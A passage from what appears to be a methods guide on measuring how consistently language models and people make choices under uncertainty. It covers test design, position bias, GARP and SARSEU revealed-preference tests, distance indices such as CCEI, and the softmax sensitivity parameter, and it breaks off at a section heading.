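1. Fix the full list of problems and the exact test.
2. Simulate several thousand agents that pick uniformly along each budget line, or give each menu option an equal chance.
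3. Run the test on every simulated agent. The share that fails is the power against random choice.
4. If the share is low, move the budgets so that they cross more centrally, or add problems, and repeat.

The simulation of random choosers should allow as many errors as the test does. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people consider related decisions together, reports how often random choosers would pass each of its tests. They would pass one test 14% of the time with no errors allowed and 40% of the time with two allowed. They would pass the strictest full test about once in ten million attempts.

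A set of choice problems should at least detect inconsistency in agents that choose uniformly at random, but this is an easy test to pass. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that budgets may cross far from where real agents choose, so problems that detect inconsistency in most uniform choosers may still miss it in real agents. They suggest building artificial agents from real choices, by drawing one person's choice on the first budget, another's on the second, and so on. In one of their illustrations with two budgets, about 12% of uniform choosers would be inconsistent, compared with either 25% or none of the artificial agents, depending on where the real choices fell. A designer can collect the real choices in a small pilot.

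It also helps to simulate agents with the specific failure of interest, such as one that is ambiguity-averse or one that maximizes expected utility but answers at random one time in five. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, find that power at ordinary sample sizes can differ greatly between theories. They argue that a pass is informative only to the extent that the data could have ruled out departures that matter. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, go further. They start by assuming random behavior and call an agent approximately consistent only if the data provide evidence against that assumption.

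### How many problems and how many repeats

Adding new problems gives an agent more chances to contradict itself, and repeating a problem shows how steady its answer is. An exact test benefits mainly from new problems, while a graded score benefits from both. Helzner presented about 100 problems three times each, for 300 choices per condition. In his simulations, doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 cut the typical error in his score by 27%. Replacing half of the 50 with problems that stated the probabilities brought no detectable gain.

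Even 300 choices can be too few for a comparison. Helzner calculated that his insurance test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably detect an effect of the model's randomness setting only if the score fell by roughly half across the range of settings he tried. Designers should decide how large a difference matters and simulate that too.

### Position and labels

An option's place in a list can affect which option is chosen, and this problem is worse with language models than in human experiments. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios labeled A and B and measured the probability of each answer. On their index, 1 means equal probabilities and 0 means that one label gets all the probability. GPT-4o averaged 0.009. Llama 3.1 8B had the best result, 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42.

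These models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds less bias in larger models and in models that reason step by step. It also warns that worked examples in a prompt can add bias if their answers favor one label.

Position bias can make an agent look consistent or inconsistent, depending on the order of the options. If bets I and III are listed first in Ellsberg's two questions, a model that always picks the first option will choose both and look like a consistent agent who expects few black balls. If I and IV are listed first, it will look ambiguity averse.

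The remedy is to show each problem in both orders. For models whose probabilities are visible, Buchanan and Foster then take half the difference between the first option's log-odds in the two orders. Suppose being first adds 2 to an option's log-odds, and the model's preference for P over Q is worth 0.5. The first option's log-odds are then 2.5 when P is first and 1.5 when Q is first. Half the difference is 0.5, which is the model's preference without the bonus for being first. This works if that bonus is the same in both orders.

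When only the choices are visible, the assessor can rotate the options, as Helzner did after early runs revealed a position problem. But pooling the results across orders can make a model that chooses by position look consistent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) pools both orders to test whether Llama models that favor gamble A over B and B over C also favor A over C. A model that always picks the first gamble would choose each gamble in a pair exactly 50% of the time, which satisfies both conditions the paper tests. The assessor should therefore report how often answers change with the order, alongside the consistency result.

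Labels can affect choices separately from position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that 43 models favored the label "A" even when the order was random, and notes that telling models about the randomization doesn't remove the bias. *Overwhelmed by Choice* found that the preference for early options persisted when the numbering was reversed. Swapping the two options while keeping A first cancels both effects, but to tell them apart, the designer also has to vary the labels independently of the order.

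### Paraphrases

A model may give different answers to the same problem when the wording changes. Andrews suggests writing the formal problem first, generating several descriptions of it, and testing all the answers together, so that contradictions between paraphrases count as violations. This makes sense because the wording of an option doesn't affect its expected utility, and because people who use these models will phrase their problems in many ways.

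The argument for treating disagreement between paraphrases as measurement error is that a paraphrase may change the problem. Song and colleagues wrote each gamble in six formats. A chance of winning appeared as 7/24 in one format and as 29.16%, which is slightly lower, in another. The prize was "$5.00" in some formats and "5.00", with no currency, in others. Song and colleagues analyzed each format separately, so disagreement between formats did not count against a model. Andreoni and colleagues likewise allow for noise from both measurement and the chooser's mistakes.

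A pass-or-fail test is also very harsh if it counts different answers to paraphrases of the same problem as contradictions. A model that changes its answer between two wordings on 2% of problems has an 87% chance of at least one contradiction in 100 problems. This objection is weaker for Andrews's own measures, which are graded.

Contradictory answers to two descriptions of the same choice should count as inconsistency when independent readers agree, before the test, that the descriptions give the same information. Treating all such contradictions as measurement error would hide instability that users need to know about. Noise should flip answers mostly on close calls and in both directions, whereas a wording that regularly pushes answers toward the safer option has changed the preference itself. Reporting consistency both within each wording and across wordings lets readers see which problem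 a model has.

### Roles

Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of problems, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, because there is no clear reason for answers given in different roles to agree. Mixing roles can therefore make a consistent model look inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found that assigned personas changed models' choices in 36% of comparisons in games about sharing, cooperation and risk.

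The evidence on whether a role makes choices less consistent within a batch is mixed. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in any of 112 comparisons, while Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Wen that expert personas substantially reduced GARP compliance. A role that supplies a rule can also create false consistency. For example, a model told to act as an extremely cautious investor can pick the safest option every time. Leaving the role out is safer unless it is part of the question.

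### Temperature and repeated calls

A language model picks each token at random from weighted possibilities, and its temperature setting controls how random the pick is. A high temperature can produce false inconsistency by making choices between closely matched options nearly random, while a low temperature can hide how closely matched they were. If a model picks option A over B 55% of the time at temperature 1, it will pick A 88% of the time at 0.1 and every time at 0. A hundred identical answers at temperature 0 are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred.

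Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no difference to their four models' consistency, and they recommend the provider's default. The temperature should stay the same for every agent and problem unless its effect is under study. A fixed random seed makes a run easier to reproduce, but repeats need different seeds or they may be identical.

The assessor must also decide whether the model can see its earlier answers. If it can, it may copy them or stick to a simple rule, and so look more consistent than it would in separate sessions. Buchanan and Foster ran every question in a fresh session for this reason. Wang and colleagues kept the history, as a human participant would, and also tried putting all 25 problems into one prompt. For risky choices, the single prompt cut Qwen's average CCEI from 0.980 to 0.739, while the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek barely changed.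 Fresh sessions are the better default for testing stable preferences, but a running conversation makes sense if that is how people will use the model.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes refuse to choose, or reply in a form that a program can't read. Counting these replies as a default choice, such as the first option, adds choices the model never made and can create contradictions. Dropping them can hide contradictions if the model refuses mainly on hard problems, because mostly easy ones remain. Asking again until the model gives a valid answer has the same drawback.

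Forcing a one-token answer makes replies readable, as Song and colleagues found, but it prevents reasoning and can hide an agent's tendency not to choose. In Buchanan and Foster's test, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the option labels. An assessor who looked only at the split between A and B would miss this.

Helzner records unreadable answers as missing, and Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of answers that are unreadable. The assessor should also report which problems they came from. If more than a handful are missing, the assessor can calculate the score twice, filling in the missing answers first in the way that most favors the model and then in the way that least favors it. If the two scores differ widely, the design needs fixing before anyone interprets the result.

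## Testing the choices exactly and measuring their distance from the theory

Economists can test choices from budget sets exactly, without assuming a formula for utility or a theory of how the agent makes mistakes. GARP is the weaker test, and SARSEU is a stricter one that tests for subjective expected utility itself. Both give only a pass or a fail, and one mistake in fifty purchases can cause a fail, so economists have also developed measures of how far the choices are from passing.

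### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Testing GARP takes three steps:

1. For each pair of purchases, work out what the second portfolio would have cost at the first one's prices. If the agent could have afforded it, the agent has revealed a preference for the first portfolio. The preference is strict if the agent would have had money left over.
2. Join these preferences into chains. If the agent preferred A to B and B to C, it has indirectly revealed a preference for A over C.
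3. Look for a chain that leads back to its starting point and includes at least one strict preference. The choices satisfy GARP if there is no such chain.

Suppose an agent makes these two purchases:

| | Price, state 1 | Price, state 2 | Bought for state 1 | Bought for state 2 | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Second purchase | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

At the first prices, the portfolio (3, 6) would have cost 2 × 3 + 6 = 12, which was over budget. At the second prices, (2, 1) would have cost only 3, so the agent strictly preferred (3, 6) to (2, 1). The two purchases reveal no other preference, so there is no cycle and GARP holds.

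Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, says that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some increasing utility function explains them. The theorem also provides a way to build one. Give each purchase t a utility level U(t) and a positive number λ(t) for the value of an extra token of income. Then look for numbers such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of portfolio s at t's prices − amount spent at t).

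In the example, U = 0 for the first purchase, U = 6 for the second and λ = 1 for both satisfy the inequalities, because 6 ≤ 0 + (12 − 5) and 0 ≤ 6 + (3 − 9). They give any portfolio (x, y) a utility equal to the smaller of 2x + y − 5 and x + y − 3. On the first budget, 2x + y − 5 can't exceed 0, so utility can't either, and (2, 1) reaches 0. On the second, x + y − 3 can't exceed 6, and (3, 6) reaches a utility of 6. Each purchase was therefore the best the agent could afford under this utility function.

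Any function built this way is concave, which roughly means the agent likes mixtures at least as much as extremes. As Echenique explains, budget data therefore can't distinguish an agent with a concave utility function from one with any other sensible utility function. This changes when the utility function must also have the expected utility form.

### The critical cost efficiency index

If the choices fail GARP, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how badly. It shrinks every budget by the same proportion, so that the agent could have afforded fewer of the portfolios it turned down.

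Suppose an agent with 12 tokens buys (5, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (3, 4.5) at prices (1, 2). At the first prices, (3, 4.5) would have cost 10.5, and at the second, (5, 2) would have cost 9, so each portfolio is strictly preferred to the other. If we multiply both budgets by a share e, the preference for (5, 2) disappears once e falls below 10.5/12 = 0.875, and the other preference disappears once e falls below 9/12 = 0.75. Removing either preference breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 0.875.

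With more purchases, each cycle breaks at its own value of e, and the lowest of these values is the CCEI. Binary search can find it by halving the remaining range with each GARP test, so ten tests locate it to within about 0.001.

As in the earlier example with round prices, a tie can leave the CCEI at 1 even though GARP fails. Andrews mentions alternative indices based on how much money a trader could extract from the agent. These are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

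Researchers also disagree about what the CCEI means. Dembo and colleagues interpret a CCEI of 0.875 as a sign that the agent wasted up to 12.5% of its budget. Echenique disputes this kind of reading in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021). One difficulty is that waste depends on what the agent wants, while the CCEI relies on whichever utility function makes the choices look most efficient. Suppose a shopper wants tokens that pay in rain but misreads the labels and spends everything on tokens that pay in dry weather. The shopper has a CCEI of 1 despite wasting the entire budget.

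### Why passing GARP is not enough

The two purchases in the first table satisfy GARP, but a risk-averse agent that maximizes subjective expected utility could not have made both. An agent is risk-averse here if each extra token is worth no more to it than the one before, so its utility is a concave function of money.

In the first purchase, the agent had two tokens in state 1 and one in state 2. It could have traded 0.01 tokens in state 1 for 0.02 in state 2. A risk-averse agent values extra tokens at least as much where it has fewer of them, so it should refuse this trade only if state 1 is at least twice as likely as state 2. In the second purchase, the agent had three tokens in state 1 and six in state 2, and could have moved tokens between the states one for one. It should refuse to move any to state 1 only if state 1 is no more likely than state 2. No single set of beliefs meets both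 conditions.

The CCEI is 1 here, so it can't detect the problem. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, attribute this to the way the index adjusts budgets. Expected utility restricts the rate at which an agent will trade tokens in one state for tokens in another, and that rate has to match the slope of the budget line. The CCEI shrinks budgets, which moves the line without changing its slope.

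*Decision Making under Uncertainty: An Experimental Study in Market Settings* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) found that most people's purchases satisfied GARP, but the vast majority of people made purchases inconsistent with subjective expected utility.

### SARSEU

In *Savage in the Market* (2015), Echenique and Saito turned this reasoning into an exact test called the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility (SARSEU), which works for any number of states and purchases. It compares payoffs, where a payoff is the amount the agent bought for one state in one purchase.

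Make a list of pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff on the left of each pair. The list is balanced if every state appears on the left as often as on the right, and so does every purchase. SARSEU requires that, for every balanced list,

the product over all pairs of (price of the left payoff ÷ price of the right payoff) ≤ 1.

The two purchases give this list:

| Left payoff | Right payoff | Price ratio |
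|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens (first purchase, state 1) | 1 token (first purchase, state 2) | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| 6 tokens (second purchase, state 2) | 3 tokens (second purchase, state 1) | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

Each state and each purchase appears once on each side, so the list is balanced. The product is 2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the choices fail the test.

The condition follows from how an expected utility maximizer shops. If it buys some of every security and its utility curve is smooth, it buys each one up to the point where

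probability of the state × marginal utility of the payoff = λ × price,

where marginal utility is the value of a little more money in that state, and λ is again the value of extra income in that purchase. Use this equation to replace every price in the product. The probabilities cancel because the states balance, and the λs cancel because the purchases balance. What remains is a product of marginal utilities at larger payoffs divided by marginal utilities at smaller ones. For a risk-averse agent, none of these ratios can exceed 1.

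Echenique and Saito also proved the converse, that any set of purchases satisfying SARSEU fits subjective expected utility with some beliefs and some concave utility function. So if the purchases pass, as Andrews points out, no further test of them could reject the theory.

A computer can test the choices without going through the lists one by one. It looks for positive numbers (a probability for each state, a marginal utility for each payoff and a λ for each purchase) that satisfy the equation above, with marginal utility never rising as payoffs grow. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes the search a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Any numbers the program finds explain the choices, and if it finds none, no explanation exists.

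### Three distances from subjective expected utility

Andrews proposes an index, E, that relaxes SARSEU by ignoring comparisons between payoffs of similar size. For a number e between 0 and 1, a pair counts only if e times the left payoff is still larger than the right payoff. E is the largest e at which the choices pass.

In the example, the comparison of 2 tokens with 1 counts only if 2e > 1, and the comparison of 6 with 3 counts only if 6e > 3. Both count when e is above 1/2, so the choices fail. When e is exactly 1/2, neither counts. The remaining comparisons (6 with 2, 6 with 1, and 3 with 1) all have the second purchase on the left and the first on the right, so no list of them can balance. The choices therefore pass, and E = 1/2.

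E is always either 1 or the ratio of a smaller payoff to a larger one. In the example, the only possible values are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. Fifty purchases over three states give 150 payoffs and up to 11,175 such ratios, but a binary search can find E with at most 14 linear programs. Unlike the CCEI, E equals 1 only if the choices pass the exact test.

The perturbation index of Echenique and colleagues, e\*, measures how much the agent's beliefs would have to change between purchases. Give the agent a separate set of probabilities for each purchase but the same concave utility function throughout. For any two states s and t and any two purchases k and l, require that

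(odds of s against t in purchase k) ÷ (odds of s against t in purchase l) ≤ 1 + e.

The index e\* is the smallest e for which such beliefs can explain all the choices. In the example, the first purchase requires odds of at least 2 to 1 on state 1, and the second requires odds of at most 1 to 1, so the odds must differ by a factor of at least 2. A factor of 2 is enough, because a risk-neutral agent with odds of 2 to 1 at the first purchase and 1 to 1 at the second would be indifferent among all the portfolios on each budget line. So 1 + e\* = 2, and e\* = 1.

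Echenique and colleagues prove that the number measuring how far the agent's beliefs would have to change also measures how far it would have to misperceive relative prices, or how far its utility would have to vary from state to state and purchase to purchase. In the example, mistaking the first price ratio of 2 to 1 for 1 to 1 would also explain the agent's choices. Taking logarithms turns the calculation of e\* into a single linear program.

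Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, keep the CCEI's method of shrinking budgets but require the utility function that explains the choices to have the expected utility form. Their score is the largest share e for which some expected utility maximizer would like each purchase at least as much as anything affordable with a share e of the original budget.

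In the example, let r be the odds of state 1 against state 2, and suppose first that the agent is risk-averse. When the first budget shrinks to 5e, the agent could still buy two tokens for state 2 and spend the rest on state 1. It can reasonably reject this portfolio only if e ≤ (6 − 2/r)/5. When the second budget shrinks to 9e, the agent could buy three tokens for state 2 and spend the rest on state 1, which it can reasonably reject only if e ≤ (2 + 1/r)/3. Raising r relaxes the first limit and tightens the second, and both equal 10/11 at r = 11/8, so e cannot exceed 10/11. A utility function that flattens sharply at two tokens and again at three can get arbitrarily close to this limit, so the score is 10/11, or about 0.91.

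Dropping the assumption of risk aversion raises the score to 1, even though no expected utility maximizer could have made both purchases exactly. Swapping the two payoffs in each purchase shows why they are inconsistent, an argument that Echenique credits to the economist Larry Epstein. In the first purchase, the agent could have had (1, 2) for 4 tokens instead of 5, so it must think state 1 strictly more likely. In the second, it could have had (6, 3) for the same 9 tokens, so it must think state 2 at least as likely. But (6, 3) lies exactly on the budget line, so even the smallest cut to the budget makes it unaffordable and removes the contradiction. The score therefore has the same problem with ties as the CCEI.

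If the assessor knows the agent's beliefs, this score is easy to compute without assuming risk aversion. Polisson, Quah and Renou proved that it is enough to check portfolios in which each payoff is either zero or one the agent chose. In the example, these amounts are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, which make 25 portfolios. The unknowns are the utilities of the five amounts, and the conditions on them are linear.

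When the agent's beliefs are unknown, each condition contains a sum of unknown probabilities multiplied by unknown utilities. Logarithms don't simplify such sums, and Echenique, Imai and Saito's market study describes the method as computationally hard in this case. With two or three states, the assessor can repeat the calculation for many possible beliefs, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows.

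Assuming equal probabilities avoids the search but can lower the score. Dembo and colleagues make this assumption in their main test, where the experiment treated the two uncertain states alike. If we assumed that the agent in the example thought the two states equally likely, its score would fall to 0.8, because it could then have had the same chances of the same two payoffs for 4 of the 5 tokens it spent.

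### What each distance responds to

The differences are clearer when only the first purchase or its prices change. The second purchase is always (3, 6) at prices (1, 1), and the CCEI is 1 in every row.

| First prices | First purchase | E | e\* | Expected utility score, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 |
| (2, 1) | (1.7, 1.6) | 0.94 | 1 | 0.98 |
| (2, 1) | (1.67, 1.67), an equal split | 1 | 0 | 1 |
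| (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.50 | 3 | 0.86 |

E depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs. It rises smoothly towards 1 as the agent approaches an equal split, where the contradiction disappears. But it stays the same when the price of state 1 doubles, even though the agent must then believe much more strongly that state 1 will occur to justify buying more for it.

The perturbation index depends on the prices and on the order of the payoffs, but not on how far apart the payoffs are. It stays at 1 as the payoffs get closer together, then drops to 0 when they become equal. The expected utility score depends on both the prices and the payoff amounts, and it doesn't jump as long as all the payoffs are positive.

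Their units differ too. E is a ratio of payoffs and the expected utility score is a share of the budget, so both run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The perturbation index is based on a ratio of odds (or of relative prices). Its best value is 0, and its highest possible value depends on the prices the assessor chose, so an e\* of 1 may not be equally bad in two experiments with different budgets.

Echenique and colleagues compared e\* with the budget-based scores in three online surveys, in which 3,724 people each made 25 purchases. Participants knew that the two states were equally likely, so they used the versions of the measures for known probabilities. CCEI and e\* were only weakly negatively correlated, at −0.18, −0.12 and −0.35 in the three surveys.

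In one survey, everyone faced the same 25 budgets, and 172 of the 1,119 participants had the same e\* of 3.5925. That number comes from the budget with prices 1 and 0.2177, since 1 ÷ 0.2177 is about 4.59, or 1 + e\*. These participants could have bought quite different amounts and still had the same e\*.

Two people from that survey show how differently the measures can rank the same person. One always bought amounts for the two states that differed by only about 1%, but usually bought slightly more for the more expensive state. This person had a perfect expected utility score of 1 but an e\* of 4.39, much worse than the median of 2.53. Another had an expected utility score of 0.66, below the median of 0.73, but an e\* of only 0.78.

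For the first person, e\* is misleading if the assessor cares about the size of the mistakes. The payoffs differ by only 1%, so the person had little to gain or lose, and E would be about 0.99 or higher. But unlike the other measures, e\* shows that this person responded to prices in the wrong direction. An assessor who reports e\* should therefore also report E or the expected utility score.

All these measures are sensitive to single bad choices, because each depends on the worst contradiction in the record. To check this, Echenique and colleagues recalculated e\* after removing each possible set of one or two purchases from a person's 25, and kept the lowest value. This required 25 + 300 = 325 recalculations per person and did not change their main results. The same check takes little computation for a language model's choices, and it shows whether a poor score comes from one slip or from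 a wider pattern.

None of the distances has a natural cutoff between small and large. Echenique and colleagues offer one for e\* by supposing that the agent maximizes expected utility but misreads prices. They simulate the misreadings and reject expected utility if the agent's e\* is larger than these would plausibly produce. At most 30%, 11% and 21% of participants in the three surveys failed this test. But the result depends heavily on how badly the researchers assume people misread prices, so the cutoff requires the kind of assumption about errors that the exact tests avoid.

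### Money and risk aversion

SARSEU, E and e\* all assume that the agent receives a single good, such as money, in each state. To apply them to an agent that receives both food and medicine, the assessor would first have to combine these into one quantity. They also assume that a unit of the good is equally useful in every state. A farmer who needs more money in a drought could fail the test for that reason alone, although Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito have a version that allows for such needs.

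The assumption of risk aversion can also make a consistent agent fail. Suppose a traveler needs 10 tokens for a train ticket, has almost no use for any other amount, and thinks state 1 has a 60% chance. With 20 tokens to spend and prices of (2, 1), the best purchase is (10, 0), which gives a 60% chance of getting the ticket. With 10 tokens to spend and prices of (1.8, 1), the traveler can't afford 10 tokens in state 1, so the best purchase is (0, 10). A risk-averse agent would make the first purchase only if it thought state 1 was at least twice as likely as state 2, and the second only if it thought state 1 was at most 1.8 times as likely. No belief meets both conditions, so the traveler fails SARSEU despite maximizing expected utility.

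This case also shows a weakness of E. The contradiction is small when measured by e\*, which is 2/1.8 − 1, or about 0.11. But E is 0, its worst possible value, because both purchases put nothing in one of the states, and a positive number stays above zero however much the assessor shrinks it. Andrews proves that E changes smoothly only where all payoffs are positive, and E is best avoided for agents that often put everything into one state.

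Such purchases were rare in the three surveys. About 76% of people never put everything into one state, and nobody did so in all 25 purchases. Echenique and colleagues take this as support for assuming risk aversion. An assessor should check how often any new kind of agent makes all-or-nothing purchases. If they are common, the Polisson, Quah and Renou score that does not assume risk aversion is the better choice.

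### Distances for menus

A menu has no budget to shrink or prices to adjust. The theory requires only that the chosen option have at least as much expected utility as every other option on the menu. Any choice would meet this requirement if the agent valued every consequence equally, so the assessor has to require strict preferences, for instance by using Savage's small bonus.

A simple measure of distance, due to Houtman and Maks (1985), is the smallest number of choices the assessor must drop to make the rest consistent. Suppose an agent answers each of Ellsberg's two questions ten times, and a bonus rules out indifference. It chooses bet I eight times and II twice, then III once and IV nine times. A probability of black below 1/3 explains the nine choices of I and III, and a probability above 1/3 explains the eleven choices of II and IV, so the assessor must drop at least nine of the twenty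 choices.

This measure is easy to understand and also applies to budget sets. In the two-purchase example, dropping either purchase is enough. But the measure can be hard to compute. There are about 17 trillion ways to drop 10 choices out of 100, so large records require specialized optimization methods.

Dropping a choice also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose an agent's other choices clearly rank four options A, B, C and D, in that order. The assessor must drop one choice whether the agent then picks B or D from a menu of all four, even though D is the worst option.

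The swaps index from Apesteguia and Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015) distinguishes the two cases. For a given ranking, it counts the options on each menu that rank above the one the agent chose, so choosing B counts as one swap and choosing D as three. The index is the smallest total that any ranking gives, with each menu weighted by how often it occurs. To test expected utility, the assessor considers only rankings that some set of probabilities and utilities could produce.

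On menus with two options, every mistake is one swap, so the two measures give the same count. The swaps index adds information only with longer menus. It also can't be applied directly to budget sets, where infinitely many portfolios may rank above the chosen one. Echenique and colleagues note that Apesteguia and Ballester suggest measuring the size of the set of better portfolios instead of counting them.

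Even the swaps index uses only the order of the options. It counts one swap whether the agent passes over an option worth 0.001 more in expected utility or one worth 0.5 more. Treating the first as a minor error and the second as a serious one requires an assumption about how the chance of an error depends on the expected utility lost.

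## Estimating sensitivity to expected utility when choices are noisy

People often change their answer when asked the same question again. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) cites experiments going back to 1951 in which people chose between the same two lotteries more than once. Many switched, even when only minutes had passed and nothing relevant to the decision had changed. Language models can also switch when their temperature is above zero.

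Exact tests handle noisy choices poorly. A single switch between the same two options counts as a contradiction if the assessor rules out ties, but shows only that the agent may be indifferent if the assessor allows them. Either way, an agent that picks the better option 95 times in 100 gets the same verdict as one that picks it 55 times. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, objected to a similar loss of information in tests that count how many responses agree with a theory but ignore any pattern in those that disagree. That pattern matters because an agent that errs only on close calls follows the theory better than one that makes as many mistakes on easy questions.

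A statistical model can use this pattern by giving each option a probability of being chosen that depends on its expected utility. The assessor then estimates how strong that dependence is.

### The softmax rule

Helzner uses the softmax choice rule. If V(r) is the expected utility of option r, the probability of choosing it is

P(r) = exp(α × V(r)) ÷ (sum of exp(α × V(j)) over every option j on the menu),

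where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter α (alpha) is zero or positive, and Helzner calls it SEU sensitivity.

Suppose three options have expected utilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. At α = 5, the exponentials are exp(4) = 54.6, exp(3) = 20.1 and exp(1.5) = 4.5, which add up to 79.2. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Other values of α give these results:

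| α | Option worth 0.8 | Option worth 0.6 | Option worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.338 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 0.018 | under 0.001 |

Helzner proves three properties that make α a measure of sensitivity.

When we divide P(r) by P(s), the sums cancel and leave exp(α × (V(r) − V(s))), so the log-odds of choosing r over s are α times the gap in expected utility. Raising α therefore always shifts the odds towards the option with the higher expected utility.

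**At α = 0, choice is random.** Every exponential becomes exp(0) = 1, so each of n options has probability 1/n.

**As α grows without limit, the probability that the agent maximizes expected utility approaches 1.** Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the best option's exponential gives P(best) = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(−α × gap) over the other options), where each gap is how far that option's expected utility falls below the best option's. If only one option is best, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, so P(best) rises towards 1. If several options tie for best, they share the probability equally in the limit.

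As α increases, a middling option can become more likely before it becomes less likely, because at first it gains more probability from the worst option than it loses to the best. The option worth 0.6 in the table follows this pattern. Its probability rises as long as its expected utility is above the menu's average, weighted by the current choice probabilities. The effect is larger if the middling option is nearly as good as the best. If it were worth 0.75, its probability would climb from 0.33 to 0.42 at an α of about 4.4 and then fall.

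### Commitment and performance

Helzner interprets α using the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between being committed to a standard and living up to it. Most people accept the rules of arithmetic and still make mistakes in sums. Similarly, an agent's beliefs and utilities determine which option it should choose by its own standards, and α measures how reliably it chooses that option.

Physicists use the same formula with a temperature equal to 1/α, but this temperature is different from a language model's temperature setting. A model set to temperature 0 may give the same answer every time and still have a low α, because those answers may not closely follow any one set of beliefs and utilities.

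If the assessor knows the expected utilities, estimating α is simple. Suppose an agent chooses 100 times between two options whose expected utilities differ by 0.2, and picks the better one 73 times. The log-odds are ln(73/27), or about 1, so α is about 1/0.2 = 5. When the differences vary across problems, the assessor can use maximum likelihood, which finds the α that makes the recorded choices most probable. With the expected utilities fixed, this search can't get stuck at a value that is only locally best. But if the agent picked the best option every time, a higher α always fits better, so there is no finite estimate. Helzner avoids this by starting from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for α. In practice, the assessor must also estimate the agent's beliefs and utilities from the same choices.

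### Why not count the best choices?

The share of problems in which an agent picks its best option is easier to understand than α, but it depends on the gap between the options' expected utilities. With two options, an agent with α = 20 picks the better one 98% of the time if the gap is 0.2, but only 60% of the time if the gap is 0.02. A less sensitive agent, with α = 5, picks the better option 92% of the time if the gap is 0.5. An assessor who gave the first agent problems with a gap of 0.02 and the second agent problems with a gap of 0.5 would wrongly rank the second as more sensitive.

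Real tasks differ in this way. Before any choices are observed, Helzner's assumptions imply that the best and worst options on a menu are typically about 0.19 apart in his insurance task and about 0.11 apart in his urn task. On two-option menus with those gaps, an agent with α = 20 would pick the better option 98% of the time in the first task and 90% in the second. Menu size also matters, since an agent choosing at random picks the best of two options half the time and the best of four only a quarter of the time.

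### Where the rule came from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a version of the rule in 1959 by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Each option's probability must then be proportional to some positive weight. Softmax is the case where that weight grows exponentially with the option's value.

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1974 from random errors. In his model, the agent adds an error to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28/α, which is 0.26 at α = 5 and 0.06 at α = 20.

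*Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994) fitted noisy-choice versions of expected utility theory and several of its generalizations to people's choices. Participants answered 100 questions, each a choice between two options, on two occasions. Because the generalizations have extra parameters, they always fit at least as well as expected utility theory, so Hey and Orme tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain. They also used the Akaike criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter. For many participants, they could not establish that several of the generalizations were better. Some apparent violations of expected utility may therefore be noise, though 200 answers per person may also be too few to reveal a real difference.

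### Errors that don't fit the rule

Softmax assumes that mistakes become rare as the gap grows, but some agents slip at the same rate on every problem. Suppose an agent picks at random one time in five and otherwise picks the best option. With two options, it picks the better one 90% of the time whatever the gap, so its log-odds are always about 2.2. An assessor would estimate α at 4.4 if every problem had a gap of 0.5, but at 22 if every gap were 0.1. Wilcox deals with slips by estimating a separate "tremble" probability, which requires problems with both large and small gaps.

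Wilcox also notes that models of this kind overestimate how often people choose dominated options. If two bags of fruit are identical except that one costs a dollar more, the difference in utility may be tiny, and softmax then predicts that people will pick the more expensive bag almost half the time.

Luce's assumption about menus can also fail. At α = 5, the odds of choosing the option worth 0.8 over the one worth 0.6 should be 2.7 to 1 whether or not a third option is present. But all the language models that Buchanan and Foster tested with a clearly worse third portfolio broke this rule. Duplicates cause a similar problem, because softmax gives two equally good bets a probability of 1/2 each, but listing one of them twice raises its total to 2/3.

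Other choice rules avoid some of these problems but can be harder to fit. Lin, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, study a broader family of rules that includes softmax and sparsemax. Sparsemax can give a poor option a probability of exactly zero. They report that maximum likelihood can be unstable in this family and can lose the convexity that makes softmax easy to fit.

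As Helzner points out, a low estimate of α could also mean that the agent maximizes something other than SEU, makes errors of another kind, or changed its preferences during the session.

### Fixing the utility scale

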